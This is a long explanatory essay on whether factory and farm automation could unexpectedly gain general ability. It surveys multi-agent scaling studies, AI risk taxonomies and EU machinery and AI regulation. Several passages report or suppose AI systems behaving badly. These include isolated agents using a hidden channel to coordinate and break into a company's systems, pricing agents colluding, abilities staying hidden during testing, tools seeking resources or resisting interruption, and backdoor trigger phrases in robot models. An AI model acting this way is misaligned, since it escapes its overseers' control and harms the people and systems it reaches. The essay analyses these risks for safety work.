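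A sudden change is easy to imagine, because a supplier could replace the scheduling software over a weekend with a version that has a record of what every other agent can do. Investigators would then at least have a clear date and two versions to compare. A gradual change would be harder to detect, since each new skill might pass its own acceptance test without anyone testing the whole network.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three signs that patchwork AGI has arrived or is approaching:

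- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range to count as general.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability, at a rate that observers can track.
- Some agents form stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which could become lasting "intelligence cores".

The first part of the first sign is far too easy to satisfy in a factory. No single control loop can refine oil, but a refinery full of them can, so the first sign depends almost entirely on its requirement for breadth. The third sign would produce false alarms, because a scheduler and a mover are supposed to exchange information constantly. Amazon's warehouse robots would also look like a core by this measure, although the DeepFleet models behind them only predict robot traffic.

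Comparing the group with a single agent would make the first sign more useful. The tester gives one agent the tools and records of all four, and as much computing time as the group had. If that agent does the job as well as the group did, it already had the intelligence, and the others contributed access to software or information. The ability belongs to the group only if the group succeeds and every agent fails when tested this way.

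### What happens when developers add more agents

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* (2026) describes an experiment close to that comparison. With the same amount of computing, a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team on reasoning problems, because teams can lose information at every handover. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text. The experiment covered only text, so it doesn't show what would happen in a factory, where agents use tools.

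Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, including some that used tools. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts. The worst did 70% worse than a single agent, on a planning task in a game where each step depended on earlier ones. Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than 45% of a task.

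The factory's work has features of both extremes. Finding prices for 200 parts is easy to divide among many agents, but a production schedule is a long chain of steps that constrain one another. Kim and colleagues also found that the extra coordination hurt performance on tasks involving many tools, which is a problem for a plant. But their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

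One reason teams of agents can disappoint is that their members give similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. They use essentially the same correction that we used to count 2,000 greenhouses with shared software as a few dozen independent trials, but here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. With 30 agents and ρ = 0.85, the team is equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.85), or about 1.2 independent agents.

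When 30 copies of a small language model debated difficult multiple-choice questions, they had agreed almost completely before the debate began. On arithmetic problems with open answers, 30 debating agents had the diversity of about two agents, while 30 that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's had the diversity of about six. Only a mixture of different models raised the limit on diversity. This partly supports the patchwork hypothesis, which assumes that the agents have different skills, but it counts against expecting much from a thousand copies of one controller.

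Other experiments have found a best team size, though it varies with the task:

| Source | What the agents did | What happened as teams grew |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* | Built web applications, in teams of 1 to 32 | Text processed per agent was lowest at about 8 agents; the total kept rising |
| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) | Answered exam questions | Accuracy could rise and then fall; on logic problems, one model's dropped by 27% between one agent and eight |
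| Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* | Guessed a flag of which each saw only a part | Groups of 16 did best; larger ones split into opposing camps |

The first of these measured cost rather than quality. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes wasted effort in an informal test in the video game. Four agents in a colony of 50 spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertiliser, when they had one piece of it and one block of wheat.

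Serious evidence also points the other way. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that larger groups may become a reliable way to turn computing power into better results. The experiments above used far fewer agents, and most used older or smaller models that had not been trained to cooperate.

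It is less clear how much the number of agents contributed. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, report the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. A hundred agents would then produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one. Imas and colleagues note that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, as attributing less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), similarly argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly.

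### Which of the parts are already general

The agents in the patchwork hypothesis are mostly language models with tools. They fall short of AGI, but each can already read a contract, write a program and explain a fault. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from fully general agents and treats large collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Neither paper tries to show that connecting narrow controllers could make them general.

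Single models have also improved since Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation group METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single agents become able to do more, fewer abilities need a patchwork of agents to explain them.

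Pricing studies show the difference a capable component makes. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents built on a language model reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Calvano's table-based programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, probably because they started with no knowledge of markets.

Capable agents can also cooperate in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a shared store of software packages. According to Imas and colleagues, they used it as a message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The store was a hidden channel, like the air between the heaters and the vents. But Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models to work together, so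 it intended the agents to cooperate, though not in this way.

A plant that connects language-model agents to its programmable logic controllers gets a network with broad abilities that can also control physical equipment. Disconnecting the language models and repeating the tests would show where those abilities came from. If the remaining network can only heat, cut and carry as before, the automation was not general without the language models.

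A network of PLCs alone is a much weaker candidate. Simple parts can make up a general whole, as switches do in a computer, and Gharbawi could reply that no neuron is intelligent either. But no process rewires a refinery's loops according to how well they handle unrelated tasks. The loops also have little storage, since 5,000 like the greenhouse's heating loop hold only 80 kilobytes in total.

Camera-guided sprayers have far more capacity, but a fleet usually runs copies of one model that doesn't learn in use and can only open nozzles. If 200 sprayers pooled their maps, they might predict where weeds will appear next spring. That would be useful, but the fleet's abilities would still be limited to weeds.

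Surprises are more likely to come from controllers that learn while sharing a resource. Suppose ten greenhouses draw hot water from the same pipe, and each has an optimiser that learns from its own energy costs. The optimisers might learn to heat at different times, or one might learn to heat early and leave the other greenhouses cold. Each optimiser's behaviour could look sensible by itself, so the growers would need to compare all ten sets of records to notice the pattern.

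## How writers on AI risk classify the possibility

Writers on AI risk are usually concerned with severe harms, up to human extinction, and their classifications sort the ways in which AI could become dangerous. Most would leave out a controller that gained general ability but used it only to schedule harvest work. The classifications are still useful here because several include systems whose abilities surprise the people who built them.

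### Timing, cause and surprise

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. This gives eight categories. For example, sabotage by a programmer before release falls in a different category from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a working machine.

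A climate optimiser that gained general ability over three winters would be hard to place in Yampolskiy's classification. His last cause, changes that a system makes to itself, could describe online learning, but after deployment he applies it to AI that is already superhuman. His category for mistakes after deployment fits better because it includes systems that keep evolving until they are unpredictable or too complex, though he doesn't explain how a narrow system would reach that point.

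Yampolskiy calls the usual film plot, in which machines become self-aware and rebel, "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. He worries most about people who build harmful AI on purpose, because they can include every other kind of danger in the design. This ranking is his own judgement, and he gives no probability estimates to support it. It is also of little help with the question here, since a system could gain general ability without becoming self-aware or rebelling.

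Critch and Krueger (2020) treat surprise as a separate category in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. This standard is extreme because the changes humanity has made include the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But a technology can be prepotent without general intelligence. A virus isn't more intelligent than a large animal in any ordinary sense, but it can kill one by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

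Developers can fail to recognise prepotence in two ways. The technology may become prepotent after deployment, while its developers lack information about its effects, ignore that information or fail to understand what it implies. Or the technology may already be prepotent, and the developers either don't check or reach the wrong conclusion. The first case resembles an ability gained after installation, and the second resembles a latent ability.

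Critch and Krueger have a separate category for technology that no single team is responsible for. In their example, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some key cognitive ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the first group's system finds and uses the algorithm.

The largest collection of such classifications is an MIT-led database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and coded them by cause where the descriptions allowed. They classified 62% of the risks as arising after deployment and 13% as arising before it, with the rest unclear or spanning both. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%.

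The coding records when a risk occurs, which may be long after the ability behind it appeared, so the 62% does not show that systems often change after installation. If the picking robot could open the chemical store on the day of delivery but first did so a year later, the risk would probably count as post-deployment. The percentages also reflect what people have chosen to write about, and the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

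The table shows where the three claims about automation would fit best, assuming that the ability led to serious harm.

| Claim | Yampolskiy | Critch and Krueger | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system gains general ability after installation | Mistake after deployment, or a change the system makes to itself | Deployed first, prepotent later | Unintentional, after deployment |
| The ability was latent from the start | Mistake before deployment | Prepotent first, then deployed | Unintentional, usually after deployment |
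| The ability belongs to a group | The system itself, after deployment, since safe AIs may be dangerous together | Development that no one team is responsible for | Multi-agent risks, which 7% of the classifications cover |

The works discussed here pay little attention to factories and farms as places where general ability might begin. They mostly treat them as things an AI runs, attacks or replaces. The MIT database can't show whether specialists have written more about this possibility, because Slattery and colleagues left out classifications limited to one sector.

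### Why surprise could make things worse

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent technology misaligned if people could not survive its deployment. They argue that a technology whose prepotence surprises its developers is especially likely to be misaligned, for two reasons:

1. The developers misjudged how much the technology could do, so they designed their precautions for a weaker system.
2. People can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth that nobody had designed with people in mind would eventually break one of those limits.

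The first step also applies on a much smaller scale. The boiler's fixed-temperature cut-out is a good precaution against an optimiser that sends bad set points, but it would not stop one that had learned to pursue its target by sending instructions to the picking robot. The grower would have had no reason to guard against this, because nobody thought the optimiser could do it.

The second step holds only for changes that are enormous and unstoppable. An operator can switch off a greenhouse controller that behaves unexpectedly, and many surprises in the plant records were improvements. Critch and Krueger also argue only about what would follow if a technology became prepotent, and they give no reason to expect that an industrial controller would. They wrote in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, because their abilities and uses were too limited.

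They also describe how testing could make a surprise more likely. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a system and discards any that show a worrying ability. The versions that remain either lack the ability or have it but didn't show it during the test. This can happen without any version intending to deceive anyone. The engineers at Yokkaichi applied a similar filter when they retrained controllers whose behaviour was hard to explain. Those controllers moved only two valves, so there was very little for a test to miss, but the same practice could matter more with a robot foundation model.

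### Dangers that need no general ability

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described an automated factory that could ruin its owner, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote. Someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. The owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does only one job, and the harm comes from a badly specified goal and the owner's slow reaction.

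In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose decisions cause the harm, and they give narrow AI a long section. One danger they describe is a computer virus with enough narrow skill to find security holes, write convincing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of machine. It could make infected factories produce toxic chemicals. Another is that food production, power and transport come to rely entirely on computers, so that a widespread failure could leave people without food or heating.

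Neither danger involves a controller becoming intelligent. A virus that turned off a greenhouse's heating in January would kill the crop with the same kind of command the grower sends every day. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a virus limited to one kind of target would not cause human extinction, and that many such attacks at once would be more dangerous. These are probably more practical concerns for a plant owner than unplanned general ability, because people already write viruses for industrial equipment.

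They mention the unplanned route only briefly, saying that AI designed only as a tool could "possibly evolve to have some form of agency", and that general AI might come from "very effective narrow AI projects". They don't develop either remark into an argument.

### Can a tool become an agent without anyone asking?

Three writers have argued more fully that general or agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone planning it. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about a result, while a tool only answers questions or carries out commands.

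In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a tool may need a powerful search to solve hard problems, and that the search will sometimes find solutions its designers never considered, such as the evolved radio receiver. A sophisticated search also needs a plan for what to explore, which data to collect and how to use its computing time. If nothing rules out plans that affect the outside world, the best-scoring plan might begin by obtaining more computers or preventing people from interrupting the search. The software would then be acting as an agent, although its designers only wanted an answer.

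In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith considers planning as a by-product of training. If planning helps a system do well at a complicated task, training may produce it whether or not the developer wanted it. His argument is close to the one about learned optimisation.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slow, and that an agent can also learn better because it chooses its own experiments and data. Owners who turn their tools into agents will therefore outcompete those who don't. In this argument, someone does decide to give the system more freedom, but the combined result of many such decisions, each sensible by itself, might be unplanned.

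Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can become extremely capable while its parts stay specialised. He pictures a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and driving, together with services that develop new services. The collection could eventually do everything a general agent could do. His case has several parts:

- **Unneeded abilities cost something.** They use up memory, computing power and training time. Developers who optimise a system for one job, with a limited budget, will therefore tend to remove them. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus won't set a speed record.
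- **No single job needs every ability.** Customers with many needs can use many services, so they have little reason to pay for one agent that does everything.
- **Most useful jobs have limits.** A program that translates a sentence gains nothing by obtaining more computers for next year. Goals such as self-preservation help only a system that is trying to affect the longer-term future.
- **Central learning beats learning alone.** If 1,000 machines pool their data, they gather a year's experience in about nine hours, and the developer can test the new version before sending it out.

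The last point counts against the idea that a greenhouse optimiser could slowly become intelligent by itself. A supplier that pools data from 1,000 greenhouses should produce better optimisers than a grower who leaves one to learn alone, so isolated learners may become less common. But pooled data would also be more varied, and variety is one of the conditions that favour broader ability. The supplier would have a chance to notice any broader ability during testing.

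Drexler warns that people could use AI services to build dangerous general agents. His example of a dangerous system has full access to the internet and is trained to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to profit from a fall in share prices. He also says that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that researchers need to study how to prevent this. His position is therefore compatible with a group of services having, as a whole, an ability that nobody planned.

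### Where the arguments part

Bostrom, Carlsmith and Drexler could all accept that training tends to keep what helps with the job and remove what helps too little to justify the resources it uses. They disagree about whether the abilities that make a system general would help with the job. Drexler's examples of unneeded abilities are specialised, such as route planning in a translation program. Bostrom and Carlsmith are concerned with planning in general, which can help with almost any difficult task. An optimiser that planned the night's heating well would score better than one that didn't, so training it to do the job efficiently would preserve its ability to plan.

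The Sokoban experiments partly support both sides. Training produced a planner, as Carlsmith's argument would predict, but it worked only on box-pushing puzzles, as Drexler would expect. Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments extend from planning within one job to competence at many unlike jobs only if a further condition holds, such as varied training or a goal that rewards success in the wider world. The climate optimiser largely lacks such a condition.

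The cost argument is weaker for robots. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but many robot controllers now start from vision-language models. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, call the ability of general-purpose frontier models to run robots "astonishing". A broad model may have far more abilities than a job needs and still be cheaper, because its developer has already paid for the training and can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

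Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a specialist tomato-picking model costs €500,000 to develop and €0.10 an hour to run. Adapting a general model costs €50,000, and running it costs €0.60 an hour. The specialist costs €450,000 more at the start and saves €0.50 an hour, so it becomes cheaper after:

450,000 / 0.50 = 900,000 robot-hours

If each robot works 4,000 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 reaches that point in under three months, but a fleet of 20 takes more than 11 years. Drexler's argument would then hold only for the large fleet. The owner of the small one would sensibly buy a general model, even though most of its abilities would go unused.

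Drexler suggests that developers could reduce this problem by extracting the skills needed for a job from a broadly trained system and putting them into a compact one. If this cut the specialist's development cost to €100,000, the specialist would become cheaper after 100,000 hours, which the fleet of 20 would reach in 15 months. Whether robots carry large latent abilities may therefore depend partly on how cheap extraction becomes.

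Drexler and Gwern disagree about what owners want. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, since a service can supply good advice and leave the choice to them. Operators at the Yokkaichi plant moved partway toward what Gwern predicts when they stopped approving each valve adjustment, but they gave the controller more freedom only within the same job. An economic reason to give a system more autonomy is not necessarily a reason to give it a wider range of tasks.

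### Harm from an economy without a mind

Some writers think automated industry could destroy humanity without any one machine deciding to do so. Critch and Krueger describe companies that run without people, perhaps first in finance, supply chains or manufacturing, and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing to trade with them and would lose influence over them. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, even though nobody was responsible for creating it.

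Critch developed this idea in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, and called the network of companies a "production web". In his story, businesses automate their management because those that keep human managers fall behind. They trade more and more with each other, too fast and in ways too complex for people to follow. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether the growth benefits anyone. Production eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

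*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a later version in which farming is central. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and gain legal and political rights. In more and more places, covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Most people eventually starve or die from other side effects, such as pollution, although killing them was never the economy's purpose.

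The dates in this scenario already look too early. Soon after 2027, it has robots making up about 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities, or roughly 200,000 robots in a city of 10 million people. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026, and note that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines. A slower timetable wouldn't show that the mechanism is wrong, though, and Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility that people can avoid.

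More seriously, an economy without people would need machines that could find ore, repair power stations, design replacements and settle contract disputes. If no single machine could do all this, the network as a whole would have to, which would make it a patchwork AGI or something close to one. In the 2025 version, each robot is more intelligent than people. These stories therefore show that a capable economy could do great harm without a central plan, but not that narrow automation could displace humanity while staying narrow.

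Drexler suggests that such an economy may tend to protect itself, gather resources and improve its technology because each part has local reasons to do so, much as an ecosystem does. He argues that this doesn't give the whole a will. If he is right, an investigator looking for the cause of the harm would do better to examine prices, contracts and ownership than to search the controllers for a hidden intention.

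### Robot hazard lists and company frameworks

Recent work on robot safety is closer to factory equipment than the extinction scenarios are, but it concentrates on newer machines. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* considers robots that take an instruction and carry out many kinds of task, with a household robot as its main example. This would include the greenhouse's picking robot but exclude the heating loop and, in its ordinary form, the climate optimiser. The paper groups the hazards under three headings:

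| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual hazards | Actions whose safety depends on the situation | Leaving a blanket on a space heater |
| Misalignment | Behaviour that conflicts with people's values, even when the user means well | Sweeping rubbish under a rug during a cleaning job |
| Adversarial actors | Misuse, and attacks on the robot's software or data | Editing a warning sign out of the camera image |

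The paper's category of misalignment includes goals that nobody trained a robot to have but that help with its main task. For instance, a robot with a difficult task might try to obtain more computing power. The paper applies Bostrom's concern about such goals to machines that can also move objects and block cameras. But it discusses robots in general and reports no experiment in which one pursued such a goal, and some of the evidence it cites comes from language models.

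Its discussion of misuse is more relevant to latent abilities. Ordinary users may discover unsafe behaviour by giving a robot instructions its designers never anticipated, and a robot with more skills can be misused in more ways. A robot can also inherit a hidden weakness from the language model inside it. For example, a particular phrase might switch off its safe behaviour, and the developer might be unable to inspect the original training data.

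Rachman and colleagues emphasise a more ordinary problem, reliability. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. With so many errors, a plant's staff could easily dismiss a sign of unexpected ability as one more fault.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that developers' pre-release tests can miss dangerous capabilities. The report covers general-purpose AI, so the warning applies much more directly to the model inside a picking robot than to a programmable logic controller (PLC).

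The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies are narrower still. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one, describing how they will test their most capable models and what safeguards they will use. The thresholds mainly concern very severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each framework applies only to the company's own models, so none of them binds a firm that makes greenhouse controllers.

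Even if that firm adopted one voluntarily, an optimiser that had learned to diagnose pumps and plan deliveries would probably not reach any of the thresholds. The picking robot might be partly covered if its backbone model came from one of these companies, but the company would test that model before another firm connected it to an arm and fine-tuned it to pick tomatoes. The tests could show that the model gives little help with making a weapon, without anyone having checked whether the finished robot can open the chemical store.

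## How machinery law and safety standards treat systems that change

Safety engineers work out how equipment could hurt someone, then limit its speed, its force and the area it can reach so that people stay safe even when the controller does something unexpected. They rarely consider how intelligent the controller is. European lawmakers have kept this approach for machines that learn and added rules about what the learning may change.

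### One command that the safety function overrides

The work starts with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways a machine could injure people, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each injury would be. For the greenhouse's picking robot, the list would include the arm hitting a worker. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by fitting weaker motors. If that isn't enough, the designer adds a safety function, which detects a dangerous condition and makes the machine safe. Warnings and training come last. Engineers also practise change control: before anyone alters the safety function, they record the change and work out what else it could affect, and afterwards they test the function again.

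Suppose a worker asks the robot to clear a crate from the aisle, a job the grower has never given it. The robot's model plans the movement and commands the arm to swing across the aisle at 1 metre per second. A second worker is walking towards it. A laser scanner measures how far away she is, and a separate safety controller compares the reading with a minimum distance:

S = v × (R + T) + a × R + B + C

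Here *v* is the person's walking speed, which engineers conventionally take as 1.6 metres per second, and *a* is the speed of the arm. R is the time the safety system takes to react, T is the time the arm then takes to stop, B is the distance it travels while braking, and C is a margin for outstretched hands and measurement error. The formula is simplified from one in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people. If *a* is 1 metre per second, R is 0.1 seconds, T is 0.3 seconds, B is 0.15 metres and C is 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

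When she comes closer than that, the safety controller cuts the power to the motors and applies the brakes. By the time the arm stops, she has walked 0.64 metres and the arm has moved 0.25 metres, so the margin of 0.20 metres remains. The model can keep sending commands, but the motors no longer respond.

The safety controller would have done the same if a software bug had caused the command. Its response doesn't depend on why the model issued the command, which makes the controller easier to test than the model. But the controller would log only that someone came too close, so a manager reading the log would not learn that the robot had started doing a new job.

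### What the standards ask for

The required reliability of a safety function depends on the hazard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. At the second level, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year could have nearly four such failures a year and still meet the target.

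The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also marks the use of AI to correct faults in safety software as "not recommended" at the upper three safety integrity levels, so a developer who uses it has to justify the choice. This doesn't restrict AI elsewhere in the plant. A climate optimiser could be a neural network of any size, provided that something simpler shuts off the boiler if it overheats.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is less restrictive about AI. It divides AI technology into three categories: technology that can meet existing safety standards, technology that would need extra measures, and technology for which no adequate measures are known. It also describes the kind of arrangement used in the greenhouse, where a conventional safety function supervises equipment that AI controls. Its three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, moves from guidance towards requirements.

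ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its 2025 revision added the limits on distance, speed and contact force from ISO/TS 15066. ISO 18497, revised in 2024, covers partly and fully autonomous farm machines, including how they detect obstacles and the zones in which they may work. Neither standard includes a test of general ability, so a driverless sprayer that could also do tasks unrelated to farming would still pass or fail on whether it stopped for people and stayed in its field.

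### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, deals directly with machines that learn. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU. Tractors have their own law, but the regulation applies to machinery mounted on them. In the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the European Union notes that some machines can already learn new actions within their defined tasks.

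Several of the duties apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.

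Other duties apply whether or not the machine learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover the five years after each upload.

These records could help an investigator with the first of the four checks, finding out what changed. But the one-year and five-year logs exist only to show an authority that the machine complies, so a grower curious about a new skill could not count on seeing them. The logs also concern safety, so an optimiser that had learned to diagnose pumps might leave no trace in either.

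Independent assessment is similarly limited, because it is required only for learning systems that ensure a safety function. The European Union's reasons for requiring it include these systems' opacity and their dependence on data. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes the requirement more broadly, stating that a notified body (an officially recognised independent assessor) must validate systems with self-evolving behaviour. If the robot used a person detector that kept learning, the detector would need this assessment. The climate optimiser would not, even if it learned every night, because its purpose is to grow tomatoes efficiently.

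The regulation's definitions also leave out "self-evolving", so the status of frozen models is unclear. According to the recitals, independent assessment should not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and that people programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen person detector can't learn while in use, but nobody programmed its rules. A manufacturer could argue that the detector isn't self-evolving, and a cautious assessor could disagree.

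### When a change requires a new assessment

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a model that stays fixed after deployment can also qualify. The Act's stricter duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. If the grading camera retrained every week on its own grades and began by marking pale tomatoes too low, it would keep learning from those low grades, and the error could persist or grow. This hazard of online learning concerns errors in an existing task and has little to do with gaining new tasks.

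The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Changes that come from continued learning don't count if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. For example, a provider might specify that the optimiser can adjust its parameters every night as long as its set points stay between 12 and 28 °C and it passes a set of tests each morning. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that a change of intended purpose should also lead to a new assessment. But the provider defines the intended purpose, so an optimiser that had become able to plan deliveries without anyone noticing would still have the intended purpose of controlling a greenhouse.

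The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the machine assessed again. If the machine has modified itself by learning, it isn't clear who that person is. A court might hold the manufacturer responsible for supplying the learning software, or the owner for leaving it running.

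### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation were both due to apply in full to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

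| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses on its own list, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in certain other products, such as lifts; also the latest date for the matching requirements for machinery |

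The additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so its exemption for learning that the provider fixed in advance may not carry over to machinery. The Machinery Regulation's own definition could have a similar effect, because it excludes changes that the manufacturer planned.

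EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. No harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation in August 2026. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on any such standards that the EU recognises under the AI Act.

The Omnibus also narrowed what the AI Act counts as a safety function. A system now performs one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union explains that systems meant solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety don't qualify. That seems to exclude the climate optimiser, the picking robot's model and the grading camera. But the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure would endanger people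 or property, and the robot's model might be one of those.

### What the rules would catch

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, when a machine goes on sale, from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour. Manufacturers are unlikely to find an unplanned ability this way, because nobody foresaw it. The rules do more to contain the effects of such an ability than to detect it.

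If the climate optimiser gained general ability after installation, the limits on learning would matter as soon as a change could create a hazard. An optimiser that began to send instructions to the picking robot would probably have gone beyond its defined task. But the manufacturer defines that task, and while "choosing set points for the heating and vents" would be a real restriction, a definition as broad as "managing the greenhouse" would allow almost anything. If the new ability only improved the optimiser's set points, it would breach no rule.

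Rules about change are harder to apply to a latent ability, because the picking robot's parameters never change. The much older provision on reasonably foreseeable misuse is more useful. It requires a manufacturer to consider uses that its instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". If a robot accepts typed instructions, someone will predictably type one unrelated to picking tomatoes. The manufacturer should therefore consider what happens when a worker asks the robot to open the chemical store, even if the manufacturer has never tested whether the robot can do so.

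The regulation requires manufacturers to assess interactions between machines that people have arranged to work as a whole, so it may cover some abilities that belong to a group. The camera, optimiser and robot might qualify if one company supplied them as a system. Ten optimisers that happen to draw hot water from the same pipe would not. Scheduling and purchasing agents that run on office computers wouldn't either, because they aren't machinery.

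The law gives some protection against hazards that nobody listed. National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, though only if someone notices the risk. The AI Act's reporting duty has the same limitation because it covers serious incidents, which under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu means something like a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. If a robot learned to repair pumps without causing such an incident, its provider would have nothing to report under this duty.

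### Where physical limits hold and where they don't

Engineers can deal well with much of this by limiting what a machine can do, whatever makes it misbehave. A hazard analysis only has to list the danger that an arm might swing at a worker, not every reason it might, because a limit on speed or distance works whatever the cause. Similarly, a boiler cut-out that opens at a fixed temperature protects a greenhouse equally well from a badly tuned controller, a jammed valve or a highly capable optimiser. This should probably reassure someone worried about unplanned intelligence in a welding cell, since learning can't give the robot stronger motors or a longer arm.

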